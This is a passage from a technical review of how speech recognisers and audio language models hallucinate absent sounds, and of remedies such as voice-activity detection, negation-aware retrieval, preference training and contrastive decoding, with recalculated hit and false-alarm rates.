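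Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced how often Whisper invents text from noise, without retraining it. They compared the decoder's internal states on noise clips that produced text with its states on clips that didn't, and found the main directions in which the two differed. While Whisper runs, their method subtracts the part of its state that lies along those directions, which raises the no-speech probability. Averaged over three model sizes and three sound collections, the rate of invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%.

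The correction also made Whisper reject real speech. In a development test with large-v3, applying the correction to every clip made Whisper discard 9.69% of clips containing speech. Applying it only when Whisper already gave at least a 5% probability of no speech reduced this to 1.85%, but the average rate of invented speech rose to 3.74%. In the final tests, this selective version still discarded between 0.41% and 9.97% of clips containing speech, depending on the model and the recordings. Much of the improvement thus resembles the effect of a stricter threshold for detecting speech, which reduces false alarms but misses more real speech.

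### What a separate detector changes, and what it misses

A voice-activity detector labels each stretch of a recording as speech or no speech, and the recogniser then transcribes only the stretches labelled as speech. Because the detector doesn't write text, it can't produce a stock phrase when nobody is speaking.

Voice activity detection can work very well, but the results depend heavily on the detector. Barański and colleagues added noise before or after recordings of speech and compared several remedies. Without processing, they detected hallucinations in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts, and the word error rate was 104.8%. (It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) Silero, a widely used detector, reduced these figures to 0.2% and 8.0%. WebRTC, an older one, reduced them only to 12.5% and 68.3%.

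Barański and colleagues also tried deleting repetitions and phrases the model is known to invent from the transcripts, which gave a word error rate of 17.1%. Combining this with Silero lowered the rate to 6.5%. They left the most common invented phrase, "thank you", off their list of phrases to delete because people often do say it.

Detectors also mistake other sounds for speech. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for Silero on ESC-50, a set of 2,000 environmental recordings, so up to 39% of such clips could still reach Whisper. The much better result above came from different noises mixed with real speech, and it counted only repetitions and phrases on the list as hallucinations. A stricter detector would let less noise through but would presumably remove more quiet or hesitant speech. That could be a particular problem for the speakers with aphasia, whose recordings already contain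 long stretches where a detector finds little or no voice.

Even a perfect speech detector detects only whether somebody is speaking. It would solve *HalluAudio*'s noise task, but not the absent-speaker task if a man is speaking and the question asks what the woman says. The model would still have to work out that none of the speech comes from a woman. Detecting speech also doesn't help when the question is about a dog or siren that isn't in the recording. Each of those sounds would need its own detector, unless a general one covered every sound a user might ask about.

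### Silence can change an answer about text

The encoder turns silence into audio tokens, as it does any other sound. In *Audio Flamingo Next*, five seconds of silence becomes about 125 tokens.

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, tested whether such input affects problems that don't involve audio. They gave six open models written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, first without audio and then with five seconds of silence, five seconds of artificial noise, or an unrelated everyday sound. Besides accuracy, they measured an influence rate:

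- influence rate = (answers that became right + answers that became wrong) / all questions

Accuracy usually fell only a little, even though many individual answers changed. One model got 79.15% of the arithmetic problems right both without audio and with silence, but 10.2% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Another model's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.8% to 76.3% with silence, and 15.7% of its answers changed. Longer silence and longer or louder noise had larger effects, while larger models of the same design were less affected.

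Some of this instability may have little to do with silence itself. Replacing silence with noise also changed 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic answers and 8.3% of Phi-4-Multimodal's. A useful comparison would be to replace the audio with a few irrelevant written words and count how many answers change. The study shows that silence can disturb a model's reasoning, but not that the model hears something in the silence.

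Telling the models to focus on the useful text or audio had little consistent effect. Li and colleagues had more success by generating eight answers to each question and taking the most common one. For the first model, this lowered the influence rate of silence on arithmetic from 10.2% to 4.3%.

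## Searches for recordings without a given sound

People also need models to handle absence when they search a sound collection, such as for rain without thunder or speech without background music. Such a search usually runs on an audio-text embedding model, which turns the search phrase and each recording into vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, tested eight versions of three such models and found that they represent "no cat meowing" much like "a cat meowing".

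### How a query ranks recordings

The model ranks recordings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

- similarity = (q · a) / (length of q × length of a)

Here q is the vector of the query and a is the vector of a recording. These models normally scale all vectors to length one, so the similarity is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

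For the query "rain", a recording needs only clear evidence of rain to score well. For "rain without thunder", thunder should also lower the score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, work out what this requires for image search, and the argument carries over to sound. Suppose that one direction in the space stands for thunder. A recording has a positive amount α in that direction if it contains thunder and zero if it doesn't, and the query has an amount β. For two recordings that differ only in the thunder:

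- score without thunder − score with thunder = −αβ

The recording without thunder ranks higher only if β is negative. If β is zero, thunder doesn't affect the ranking and the two recordings tie. If β is positive, the recording with thunder incorrectly ranks higher.

Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that training does not push β below zero. A caption that rules out thunder comes with a recording that has none, so α is zero and β doesn't affect how well the pair matches. But ordinary training also pushes mismatched pairs apart, so pairing "rain without thunder" with a recording of a thunderstorm should push β down. They reply that "without" occurs in all such captions and any given sound in very few, so the model learns a general shift for the word and little about the sound it applies to. This seems a good explanation of why negation is hard to learn, but it assumes a simplified text encoder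 that adds up word vectors, so it doesn't prove that one vector can't express "without thunder".

Models also have few examples of negation to learn from. *Know-Thy-Not* cites a count that found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in one huge image collection.

### Two tests made from existing captions

Kuan and Lee's benchmark, NegEval-Audio, uses recordings from AudioCaps and Clotho. They prepared each clip in three steps:

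1. A language model lists the sounds in the caption, such as a dog barking and rain falling.
2. It proposes sounds that would fit the scene but that the caption doesn't mention, such as human speech or thunder.
3. An audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers "Does the audio contain the sound of …?" for each proposal. The researchers keep only the sounds that it reports as absent.

The first task, Retrieval-Neg, searches with captions that also name one of these plausible sounds as absent, such as "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The collection stays the same, and the correct result is the clip that the caption describes. On AudioCaps, averaged over the eight models, the share of queries that returned this clip first fell from 34.1% to 26.1%, and the share that returned it in the top ten fell from 82.8% to 75.1%. On Clotho, the share that returned it first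 fell less, from 16.1% to 14.4%, and one model improved slightly.

A model that ignored the added phrase would have shown little or no drop. Few clips in an ordinary collection contain a dog, rain and speech together, so ignoring "no human speech" rarely causes a wrong clip to outrank the right one. Kim, Choi and colleagues make this point about image benchmarks. The drop therefore suggests that the phrase made the results worse, probably by shifting the query towards recordings of speech. Some of the drop could also come from the longer query, or from the language model that reworded each query to make it sound natural. A control that added and reworded a phrase without negation would separate these effects.

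The second task, MCQ-Neg, offers four descriptions of a clip, and the model picks the one whose vector is most similar to the recording's. The table gives the range of accuracies across the eight models:

| What the correct option does | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms sounds that are present | 67.4–85.4% | 41.1–75.0% |
| Affirms present sounds and denies an absent one | 14.0–51.3% | 19.7–49.9% |
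| Denies an absent sound | 0.2–1.1% | 1.9–7.1% |

### Scores far below chance

Guessing among four options would give an average score of 25%, and the chance of getting at most one of a hundred questions right would be less than one in a billion. A model that scores 1% must therefore be responding to some difference between the correct option and the others, and consistently choosing one of the others.

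Suppose a clip contains a dog barking and rain but no speech, and the options are "There is no human speech", "There is no dog barking", "There is no rain" and "Human speech can be heard". A model that ignores the word "no" treats these options as speech, barking, rain and speech. It detects the barking and the rain, so it wrongly picks "There is no dog barking" or "There is no rain". The more accurately it detects sounds, the more certain this mistake becomes, whereas a model that detected nothing and guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time.

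The format comes from an image benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). On one set of pictures, the image model CLIP got 82% of the affirmative questions right and 3% of the negated ones. When such models were wrong, most of them often chose a sentence that denied something visible in the picture.

The near-zero scores are good evidence that the models match the sounds mentioned in an option and ignore whether they are described as present or absent. However, the scores don't reliably show how severe the problem is, because with these wrong options, a model that fails to process "no" will almost certainly answer incorrectly. The same models would presumably score much closer to chance if the wrong options negated other absent sounds.

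### Using a fallible listener to verify absence

Kuan and Lee use an audio language model to establish that a sound is absent, a task at which such models often fail. They defend this choice by arguing that the model only has to detect sounds, not interpret a negated sentence, and that it works differently from the models under test. This is only partly reassuring, because the false alarms in earlier sections came from the same kind of question, with no negation.

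A better defence is that affirmative bias shrinks the benchmark without making the remaining items wrong. The bias leads the verifier to detect sounds that aren't there, so the researchers discard usable items. An item stays in the benchmark with the wrong answer marked as correct when the verifier misses a sound that is there, and affirmative bias doesn't cause that error.

These searches need a model with a low miss rate, and Qwen2.5-Omni isn't an ideal choice because it leaned towards "no" on *HalluAudio*. Its "no" answers there multiplied the odds that a sound was present by about 0.12. If a fifth of the proposed sounds were in the clips (a made-up figure), 3% of the sounds it judged absent would in fact be present.

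The human check gives a similar number. A listener judged 460 sounds that had passed, from 200 clips, and agreed in 445 cases (96.7%). With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. The check also relied on a single listener, who may have missed faint sounds. Even so, wrong labels on a few per cent of items can't lower a score from 25% to 1%.

Discarding these items affects what the benchmark measures. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 28% of plausible absent sounds, and it may be especially likely to accept those that resemble something in the clip. Discarding such sounds would leave an easier set, much as the similarity filter in the multi-event study did.

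### Matched recordings with and without the sound

Kuan and Lee also ran a more controlled test using recordings they had mixed themselves, so they knew what each one contained. They joined two sounds from ESC-50 into a ten-second clip, such as a dog followed by rain. They then added a third sound, such as thunder, to one copy of the clip, and a filler of the same broad category and similar loudness, such as wind, at the same point in another copy. They made 1,000 such pairs and used them to test the five versions of LAION-CLAP, a widely used embedding model, and WAVE-7B, which is built on a multimodal language model.

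They first compared the text vectors alone. The query "a dog and rain, with no thunder" should be far from "a dog and rain, with thunder", since the two contradict each other. To get a scale, they also replaced one of the sounds in the query with a different one, and computed:

- ratio = (1 − similarity to the version with thunder) / (1 − similarity to the version with a sound replaced)

The ratio was 0.30 for LAION-CLAP and 0.12 for WAVE-7B. By this measure, negating a sound moved the vector only 30% as far as swapping one did, or 12% in WAVE-7B. (In straight-line distance, which grows with the square root of one minus the similarity, the figures would be about 55% and 35%.)

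The contradictory version was slightly closer to the query than a paraphrase with the same meaning. Some of that closeness may only reflect shared words, because the paraphrase reversed the order of the first two sounds and replaced "no" with "without".

The vectors also held little information about which sound the query negated. In LAION-CLAP, queries that named the same three sounds but negated different ones had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for queries that differed in one of the sounds. A bare list of the three sounds had a similarity of 0.82 to the full query.

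They then compared each query with the two recordings. The margin is the query's similarity to the recording with thunder minus its similarity to the one without, so it should be negative for "with no thunder". For LAION-CLAP, the margin averaged +0.072 when the query asked for the third sound and +0.018 when the query excluded it. The word "no" therefore cut the margin by three-quarters but didn't make it negative. For WAVE-7B, the best model at ordinary retrieval, the margin fell only from +0.022 to +0.016.

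A query that mentioned only the dog and the rain would be a useful baseline. Its margin should be close to zero because the thunder and the filler are matched. If it is, a user of these models would do better to leave thunder out of the query than to ask for recordings without it. Kuan and Lee wrote such queries but don't report their margins.

Work on images suggests that the text encoder registers negation at some point. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could distinguish negated captions from plain ones with at least 99% accuracy from the fourth layer of CLIP's text encoder. Negation was easier to detect in the middle layers than in the late ones, so some of this information may be lost before the final vector. But a classifier can do this by detecting the word "no", without any information about what the word applies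 to. Similarly, Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP, a model trained specifically on negation, separated negated captions from plain ones but placed nearly all the negated captions at the same point, whichever object they excluded.

### Subtracting the unwanted sound

A simple correction is to subtract the unwanted sound from the query:

- e* = e_C − λe_neg

Here e_C is the vector of the whole query, e_neg is the vector of the unwanted sound alone, and λ sets how much to subtract. Kuan and Lee used λ = 0.2 throughout.

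Take an invented space with three directions, for rain, thunder and birdsong. Let "rain without thunder" be (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a positive thunder component because the model has mostly overlooked "without". Let "thunder" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with rain because the two often occur together. With λ = 0.2, the corrected query is

- (0.8, 0.6, 0) − 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.68, 0.44, 0)

Three recordings have the vectors (1, 0, 0) for rain alone, (0.71, 0.71, 0) for rain with thunder, and (0, 0, 1) for birdsong. These are the dot products for different values of λ. Rescaling the corrected query to length one would not change the order of the recordings.

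| λ | Rain alone | Rain with thunder | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.99 | 0 |

At λ = 0.2 the gap narrows, but the thunderstorm still ranks first. At 0.6 the ranking is correct. At 2 the subtraction has removed so much of the rain that birdsong ranks first.

The real results follow this pattern. Adding the negated phrase had lowered the share of AudioCaps queries with the right clip in the top five by almost 10 points. The correction with λ = 0.2 raised that share by an average of 1.2 points, with changes ranging from −1.3 to +4.1 points across models. On Clotho, the average gain was 1.7 points. Much larger values of λ ruined the search. At λ = 8, WAVE-7B had the right clip in the top five for 2.3% of the AudioCaps queries, down from 75.2% without correction.

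WAVE-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 43.5% to 54.5% on AudioCaps and from 42.2% to 52.4% on Clotho. The other seven models gained at most 3.5 points, and two of them lost a little on Clotho. Kuan and Lee report these figures only as averages over the three types of question, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the questions with near-zero scores. The correction also requires knowing which sound the query excludes. That's easy in a benchmark, but an ordinary search box would need a parser to identify that sound.

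Kim, Choi and colleagues claim that corrections to the query can at best make the model ignore the unwanted item. That holds for the method they analyse, which removes the item's direction exactly. Subtraction can also penalise recordings that resemble the unwanted sound, because the dot product of e* with a recording equals the original score minus λ times the recording's similarity to that sound. But a recording of rain alone also has some similarity to "thunder", so it receives part of the penalty.

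Their own method reduces this problem with a threshold. It scores each image separately for the unwanted object and applies most of the penalty only if that score exceeds the image's score for the wanted objects. They tested it on collections in which every image showed the wanted object and some also showed the unwanted one, so models could no longer do well by ignoring the exclusion. Average precision, which is higher when correct images rank nearer the top, was 61–63% for nine unmodified models, 72–81% after removing the unwanted direction, and 82–87% with the separate penalty. The same approach should be easy to try on audio, but it depends on the model recognising faint thunder.

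Retraining on negated captions also helps image models. Alhamoud and colleagues used it to raise CLIP's top-five retrieval on negated queries from 48.0% to 57.8%. Further training on ordinary captions alone raised it to 54.5%, so the negated captions account for only about a third of the improvement.

### Supported, contradicted or left open

In audio-entailment tests, a model must decide whether a recording supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Most yes-or-no tests lack the third option. *Audio Entailment*, by Deshmukh, Han and colleagues, gives the example of a person flipping quickly through a book. The recording supports "A person is moving the pages of a book or paper" and leaves open whether the person is organising documents. By the paper's relaxed standard of what a human listener would typically conclude, it contradicts "A person is typing on a computer keyboard".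 But somebody could be typing too softly to hear, so this last judgment is also an inference from the absence of a sound.

Language models wrote the statements from five captions per clip, and human annotators checked them. The instructions told the language models to avoid negations, so the test measures whether a model accepts unsupported claims, not whether it understands "no". Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Afrispeech Semantics*, built a similar test from recordings of African-accented English speech. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models for each correct answer:

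| Model | Recordings | Supported | Left open | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Everyday sounds (Clotho) | 90% | 16% | 57% |
| SALMONN | Everyday sounds (Clotho) | 68% | 7% | 82% |
| GAMA | Everyday sounds (Clotho) | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| LAION-CLAP | Everyday sounds (Clotho) | 67% | 36% | 50% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Speech | 98% | 4% | 89% |
| Kimi-Audio | Speech | 87% | 7% | 96% |
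| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech | 86% | 34% | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech | 74% | 53% | 87% |
| LAION-CLAP | Speech | 30% | 32% | 38% |

Most of the generative models did worst when the recording didn't show whether the statement was true. GAMA did better than the other two on everyday sounds. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which about 6.5% of the answers are that the audio doesn't provide enough information. They add that such training can cause false refusals, where a model answers "I cannot say" even though the recording supports the statement.

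LAION-CLAP doesn't generate text, so the researchers used its similarity score to classify each statement. They treated a high score as supported, a middling score as open, and a low score as contradicted. This worked moderately well for everyday sounds but no better than chance for speech. A recording can closely resemble a statement and still leave it open, and a single similarity score can't distinguish that case from one where the recording supports the statement.

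Deshmukh and colleagues report that the vectors contain information missing from the score. When they trained a linear classifier on the vectors of the recording and the statement, placed end to end, the accuracy of one embedding model rose from 52% to 83%. But a linear classifier adds up separate contributions from the two vectors, so it can't check whether they match. The recording alone gives no clue to the answer, because each recording comes with one statement of each kind. The classifier therefore probably relied mostly on the wording of the statements. Statements that go beyond the recording, for instance, tend to add people, places or purposes.

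The bias towards "supported" also varies between tests. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026), which tested models on interviews with children who stutter, reports that two versions of Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 97% and 100% of the supported statements but 12% and 9% of the contradicted ones. On the accented speech, Audio Flamingo 3 had recognised 89% of the contradictions. Kimi-Audio, which accepted nearly every absent sound in *HalluAudio*, recognised 81% of the contradictions in the children's interviews, more than any other model.

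## Training and prompting models to recognise absence

Captions name the sounds somebody noticed, so a model trained on them gets little practice at recognising which sounds are missing. Kuan and Lee (2025) provided that practice with a training method called LISTEN, described in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*.

### Lists of absent sounds as training text

LISTEN joins Whisper's audio encoder to a text model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, through an adapter. Kuan and Lee left the encoder and LLaMA unchanged and trained only the adapter, in three steps:

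1. They gave LLaMA a clip's caption or tags, with phrases around it marking it as the content of a recording.
2. They asked LLaMA to "replay the audio", or to identify sounds that are absent, and kept its reply.
3. They replaced the caption with the adapter's vectors for the actual recording, and trained the adapter so that LLaMA would produce the same reply.

Given the caption "A woman talks nearby as water pours", LLaMA writes one kind of reply that mentions the water and the woman, and another that lists a car driving by, birds chirping and a dog barking as absent.

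To find out whether the lists of absent sounds matter, Kuan and Lee compared training sets of equal size. One contained only descriptions of present sounds, and in the other, half of the examples were lists of absent ones. A third setting put both into a single reply, with half as many examples. They repeated all three with text written by Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of LLaMA. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F follow from them:

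| Training text | Accuracy | Yes answers | F1 on no-questions | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, present only | 66.3% | 74.8% | 55.2 | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA, present and absent | 77.5% | 63.4% | 74.0 | 90.9% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA, both in one reply | 74.5% | 61.7% | 71.1 | 86.2% | 37.2% |
| Gemini, present only | 50.4% | 98.7% | 3.4 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Gemini, present and absent | 52.6% | 80.0% | 32.3 | 82.6% | 77.4% |
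| Gemini, both in one reply | 62.1% | 38.7% | 66.0 | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Calculating H and F requires the share of test questions whose right answer is yes, which the paper doesn't state. But it also reports F1 for the answer "yes", and the definition of F1 implies that

- true yes share + model's yes share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1 for yes)

In the first row, F1 for yes is 73.1, so the right side is 0.337/0.269 = 1.25. Subtracting the model's yes share of 0.748 gives a true yes share of about 50%, and the second row gives the same result. On a balanced test, H equals accuracy plus the model's yes share minus 0.5, and F equals the model's yes share minus accuracy plus 0.5.

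Adding lists of absent sounds lowered the false-alarm rate by 23 points and left the hit rate almost unchanged. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.1 to 1.7, so the improvement was not due to greater caution alone, which would have lowered both rates. Accuracy on Clotho-AQA, a general set of questions about everyday recordings, also rose, from 81.5% to 84.3%.

This is the closest to a causal test of the training data, since the amount of data and the model's design stayed the same. But the table gives only one result per setting, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary if the researchers repeated the training. We also can't tell whether the model learned which sounds are missing from which clips, or mainly how to write about missing sounds. Training on the same lists, shuffled among the clips, would distinguish between these possibilities.

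LISTEN's lead over other models is weaker evidence that it is better at telling present sounds from absent ones. SALMONN-13B scored 70.8% on the same test and answered yes 76.8% of the time, which gives a hit rate (H) of 97.6% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 56.0%. Its d′ is about 1.8, slightly above LISTEN's. LISTEN scores higher because its threshold for answering yes is closer to neutral. It also needed far less audio, 316 hours against 1,044.

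### The author of the training text

In the Gemini rows, the model said yes to almost everything when the text described only present sounds. Adding descriptions of absent sounds lowered the share of yes answers to 80%, but the model still barely distinguished present sounds from absent ones.

A likely reason is that LLaMA already produces its own replies when it reads the caption. The adapter therefore only has to make the recording's vectors work like the caption. With Gemini's text, the adapter also has to push an unchanged LLaMA towards another model's phrasing, which has nothing to do with the sound. Gemini may also have chosen different sounds and details, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. Templates with the original captions as the target text did just as badly, with 99.1% yes answers. (The accuracy printed for them, 54.4%, is impossible on a balanced test with that many yes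 answers, so one of the figures must be wrong or based on a subset.)

LLaMA had no access to the recordings, so it inferred the absent sounds from what the captions and tags left out. The recording of the woman with the water, for example, could also contain birdsong that nobody labelled. Treating such sounds as absent would train the model to deny audible sounds, probably quiet ones in the background. The steady hit rate is only partly reassuring, because the test's questions about present sounds also rely on labels. A model could lose the ability to report sounds that annotators tend to omit and still score just as well.

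*From Alignment to Advancement* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations with BALSa, a related framework that also generates caption-style training text. Sun, Zhou and colleagues took a different approach, training SpotSound to locate sounds in time, and compared it with existing models on their own benchmark. Qwen2-Audio accepted 55.5% of present sounds and rejected 78.0% of absent ones, while the SpotSound version based on it accepted 85.3% and rejected 88.3%. The comparison covers the whole training procedure, so it doesn't show how much any one part contributed.

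### Preference training against false premises

LISTEN's test asks directly whether a sound is present. Seth and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni for questions that take an absent sound for granted. The first was to add "Let's think step by step" to each question. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs came from AHA-Guard, their set of 120,000 examples. The table gives the share of absent sounds that the model accepted as real:

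| Qwen2.5-Omni | Random, direct | Random, presupposing | Plausible, direct | Plausible, presupposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.58% | 68.74% | 28.32% | 79.19% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 13.56% | 82.90% | 21.59% | 86.87% |
| Preference training | 13.88% | 39.01% | 33.16% | 40.24% |

Step-by-step prompting improved answers to direct questions but worsened answers to questions that presuppose a sound is present. Perhaps the extra reasoning starts from the question's premise, though the paper doesn't test this. If asked how far away the gulls are, for example, a model might first consider how loud they sound, which already assumes there are gulls in the recording.

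Preference training was much more effective against false premises. Acceptance of plausible sounds in presupposing questions fell by 39 percentage points from 79.19%, which is the relative reduction of "up to 49%" given in the abstract. However, acceptance of plausible sounds in direct questions rose by 5 points. When misleading speech accompanied a presupposing question about a plausible sound, the trained model still accepted the sound 86.63% of the time, down from 96.71%.

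Training a model to reject false premises could also teach it to deny real sounds. Seth and colleagues tried to prevent this by including ordinary factual questions, in which the rejected answer leaves out a real sound or adds a false one. They conclude that the training works "without introducing rejection bias", but they report no results for sounds that are present. The small rise on plausible direct questions suggests that the model didn't learn to deny everything, but we still don't know the hit rate. The training and test questions also came from the same procedure, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the question style.

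### Describing the clip before answering

Another remedy, which Kuan and Lee (2024) call MATCH in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, leaves the model unchanged. The model first responds to "Describe the audio", then receives the yes-or-no question with its own description still in the conversation.

They tested MATCH on recordings that they had mixed themselves. Each pair had the same background and two added sounds, and one version also had a third sound. The question was whether that third sound was present, so the right answer was yes for one version and no for the other. The paper reports how often models were right about both versions, and how often they were right only about the version with the sound. The sum of the two is the hit rate. The false-alarm rate comes from the paper's recall for "no":

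| Model | H, asked directly | F, asked directly | d′ | H, after describing | F, after describing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 97.3% | 83.7% | 0.9 | 80.2% | 46.8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.2% | 88.5% | 1.2 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0.8 |
| SALMONN-7B | 96.4% | 88.7% | 0.6 | 62.7% | 39.7% | 0.6 |
| SALMONN-13B | 94.0% | 76.5% | 0.8 | 44.7% | 16.8% | 0.8 |

Kuan and Lee report significant improvements, and accuracy rose for all four models, from 54.4% to 67.1% for Qwen2-Audio. But the description hardly changed how well three of them separated present sounds from absent ones. It made them less likely to say yes, and SALMONN-13B then missed more than half of the sounds that were present. Qwen2-Audio appears to have become worse at separating the two, although its original sensitivity is very uncertain because its initial hit rate was above 99%.

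We would expect this if a model answers from its own description, like the caption-reading system in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*. Describing the clip first lowers accuracy for a model that already tends to answer "no". Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "yes" for 44% of present sounds when asked directly but only 4% after describing the clip, and its accuracy fell from 54.1% to 45.3%.

Preference training seems to have achieved more on the same task. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio to distinguish intact recordings from distorted ones when choosing an answer, and reported a gain of 27.4 points in accuracy. With a d′ of 1.2, even a neutral threshold gives only about 73% accuracy on a balanced test. From a starting accuracy of 50%, the reported gain would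 bring accuracy to about 77%, so a change of threshold alone could hardly produce it.

### Noise as an example of saying less

Huang, Zaman and Unoki (2026) worked on descriptions instead of yes-or-no answers in *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs*. They put three short clips of artificial noise in the prompt, each with a deliberately vague description such as "continuous background noise", and used an audio encoder to select the clips most similar to the recording. The examples are meant to show the model how to describe a sound when the evidence doesn't identify its source.

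On 1,000 clips with manually corrected captions, the share of Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 26.53% to 16.98%. The share containing completely invented events fell from 10.25% to 7.64%. Using real recordings with ordinary captions as the examples didn't help, and the hallucination rate was 27.54%.

The researchers didn't measure how many real sounds the descriptions still mentioned, so the effect on those sounds is unknown. The wording did become less specific, since the share of descriptions containing a verb from a list of concrete sound events fell from 8.3% to 4.9%. Huang and colleagues say the model became over-conservative when they used fixed noises without selecting similar ones. But event verbs were even rarer in the version with selection, so selection may not have solved the problem.

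### Subtracting the answer to silence

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses its words. The version by Hsu and colleagues, Audio-Aware Decoding, runs the question once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method combines the two:

- new score = (1 + α) × score with the recording − α × score with silence

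The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "yes" leads "no" by 1 point with the recording and by 3 points with silence. With α = 1, the new lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The model originally favoured "yes" even though the recording made that answer less likely than silence did.

In general, the model now answers yes only if the lead of yes over no with the recording exceeds α/(1 + α) times the lead with silence. If the lead with silence were the same for every question, the method would just be a stricter threshold. It can improve sensitivity only because that lead varies between questions, for instance if the text model favours yes more strongly for common sounds than for rare ones.

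For Qwen2-Audio and random absent sounds, Hsu and colleagues report accuracy and the share of yes answers at five strengths. Their test is balanced, so the other columns follow:

| α | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 92.0% | 73.2% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 91.5% | 50.5% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | 76.2% | 85.8% | 33.4% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 76.7% | 76.1% | 22.7% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
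| 2.0 | 73.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 1.4 | +0.4 |

Up to α = 1, the method removes false alarms while losing almost no hits. Beyond that, it mostly trades hits for fewer false alarms.

Chang and colleagues added a second step, TAD, which subtracts a further 2.5 points from "yes" unless its lead over "no" is at least 0.2 points larger with the recording than with silence. Qwen2-Audio's false-alarm rate on random sounds fell from 73.4% to 14.2%, and its hit rate fell from 92.0% to 84.4%. Chang and colleagues report a higher hit rate, 91.1%, for Hsu and colleagues' method, but that figure seems to belong to the weaker setting. Chang and colleagues' table implies a hit rate of about 86% at α = 1, so TAD lowered the hit rate very little further.

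The same step did not bring Gemma-3n the same benefit. At α = 1, its false-alarm rate on random sounds fell from 45% to 6%, but its hit rate fell from 78% to less than a third, and its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 58.9%. F1 for the answer "no" still rose from 0.622 to 0.710, but this measure favours a bias towards answering "no".

That score is also a limited measure for plausible absent sounds. Hsu and colleagues' method raised Qwen2-Audio's F1 on them from 0.281 to 0.435, but accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.0%. F1 rose because the model answered "no" more often, both correctly and incorrectly. The plausible set's hit rates and sizes, discussed earlier, are inconsistent, so these results don't prove that contrast fails on plausible sounds, but they also give no evidence that it works.

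### A one-word answer and other contrasts

A simple instruction can provide much of the same benefit. Grace, Huo and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding*, told Qwen2-Audio to answer "with exactly one word: yes or no". On Kuan and Lee's mixed recordings, the share of yes answers fell from 90.4% to 71.0%, and accuracy rose from 56.9% to 67.9%. Adding contrastive decoding against silence reduced the yes share to 51.8% and raised accuracy to 72.4%. Contrastive decoding without the instruction reached 70.9% accuracy, so the gains from the two methods largely overlap.

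Converting the results to hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (F) shows that the instruction lowered H from 97% to 89% and F from 84% to 53%. The contrast then lowered them to 74% and 29%. Sensitivity rose a little with the instruction, from about 0.95 to 1.1, and hardly changed with the contrast. Audio Flamingo 3 gained less from the instruction, rising from 66.9% to 69.5%.

Grace and colleagues also replaced silence with 105 altered versions of the recording. For Audio Flamingo 3, raising the pitch by two octaves gave 73.9% accuracy on questions about whether a sound was present, compared with 73.1% for silence. Playing the recording backwards worked best for questions about order. A small network that picked one of four options for each question raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 76.7%. That network was trained on labelled answers and had access to the model's internal states, so it may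 partly have learned to predict the answer itself. Training an equally small network to output yes or no directly would be a useful comparison.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* that contrastive decoding helps most with errors that come from ignoring the audio or guessing. On general multiple-choice questions, the two most effective methods corrected 41.2% of the cases where Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly claimed that there was no audio, but only 19.1% of its plain wrong assertions. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were plain assertions, and its accuracy on one test fell from 75.0% to 73.9% when silence was used as the contrast. Confidently claiming that an absent sound is present seems to be the type of error that is hard to correct, though these tests didn't ask about absent sounds.

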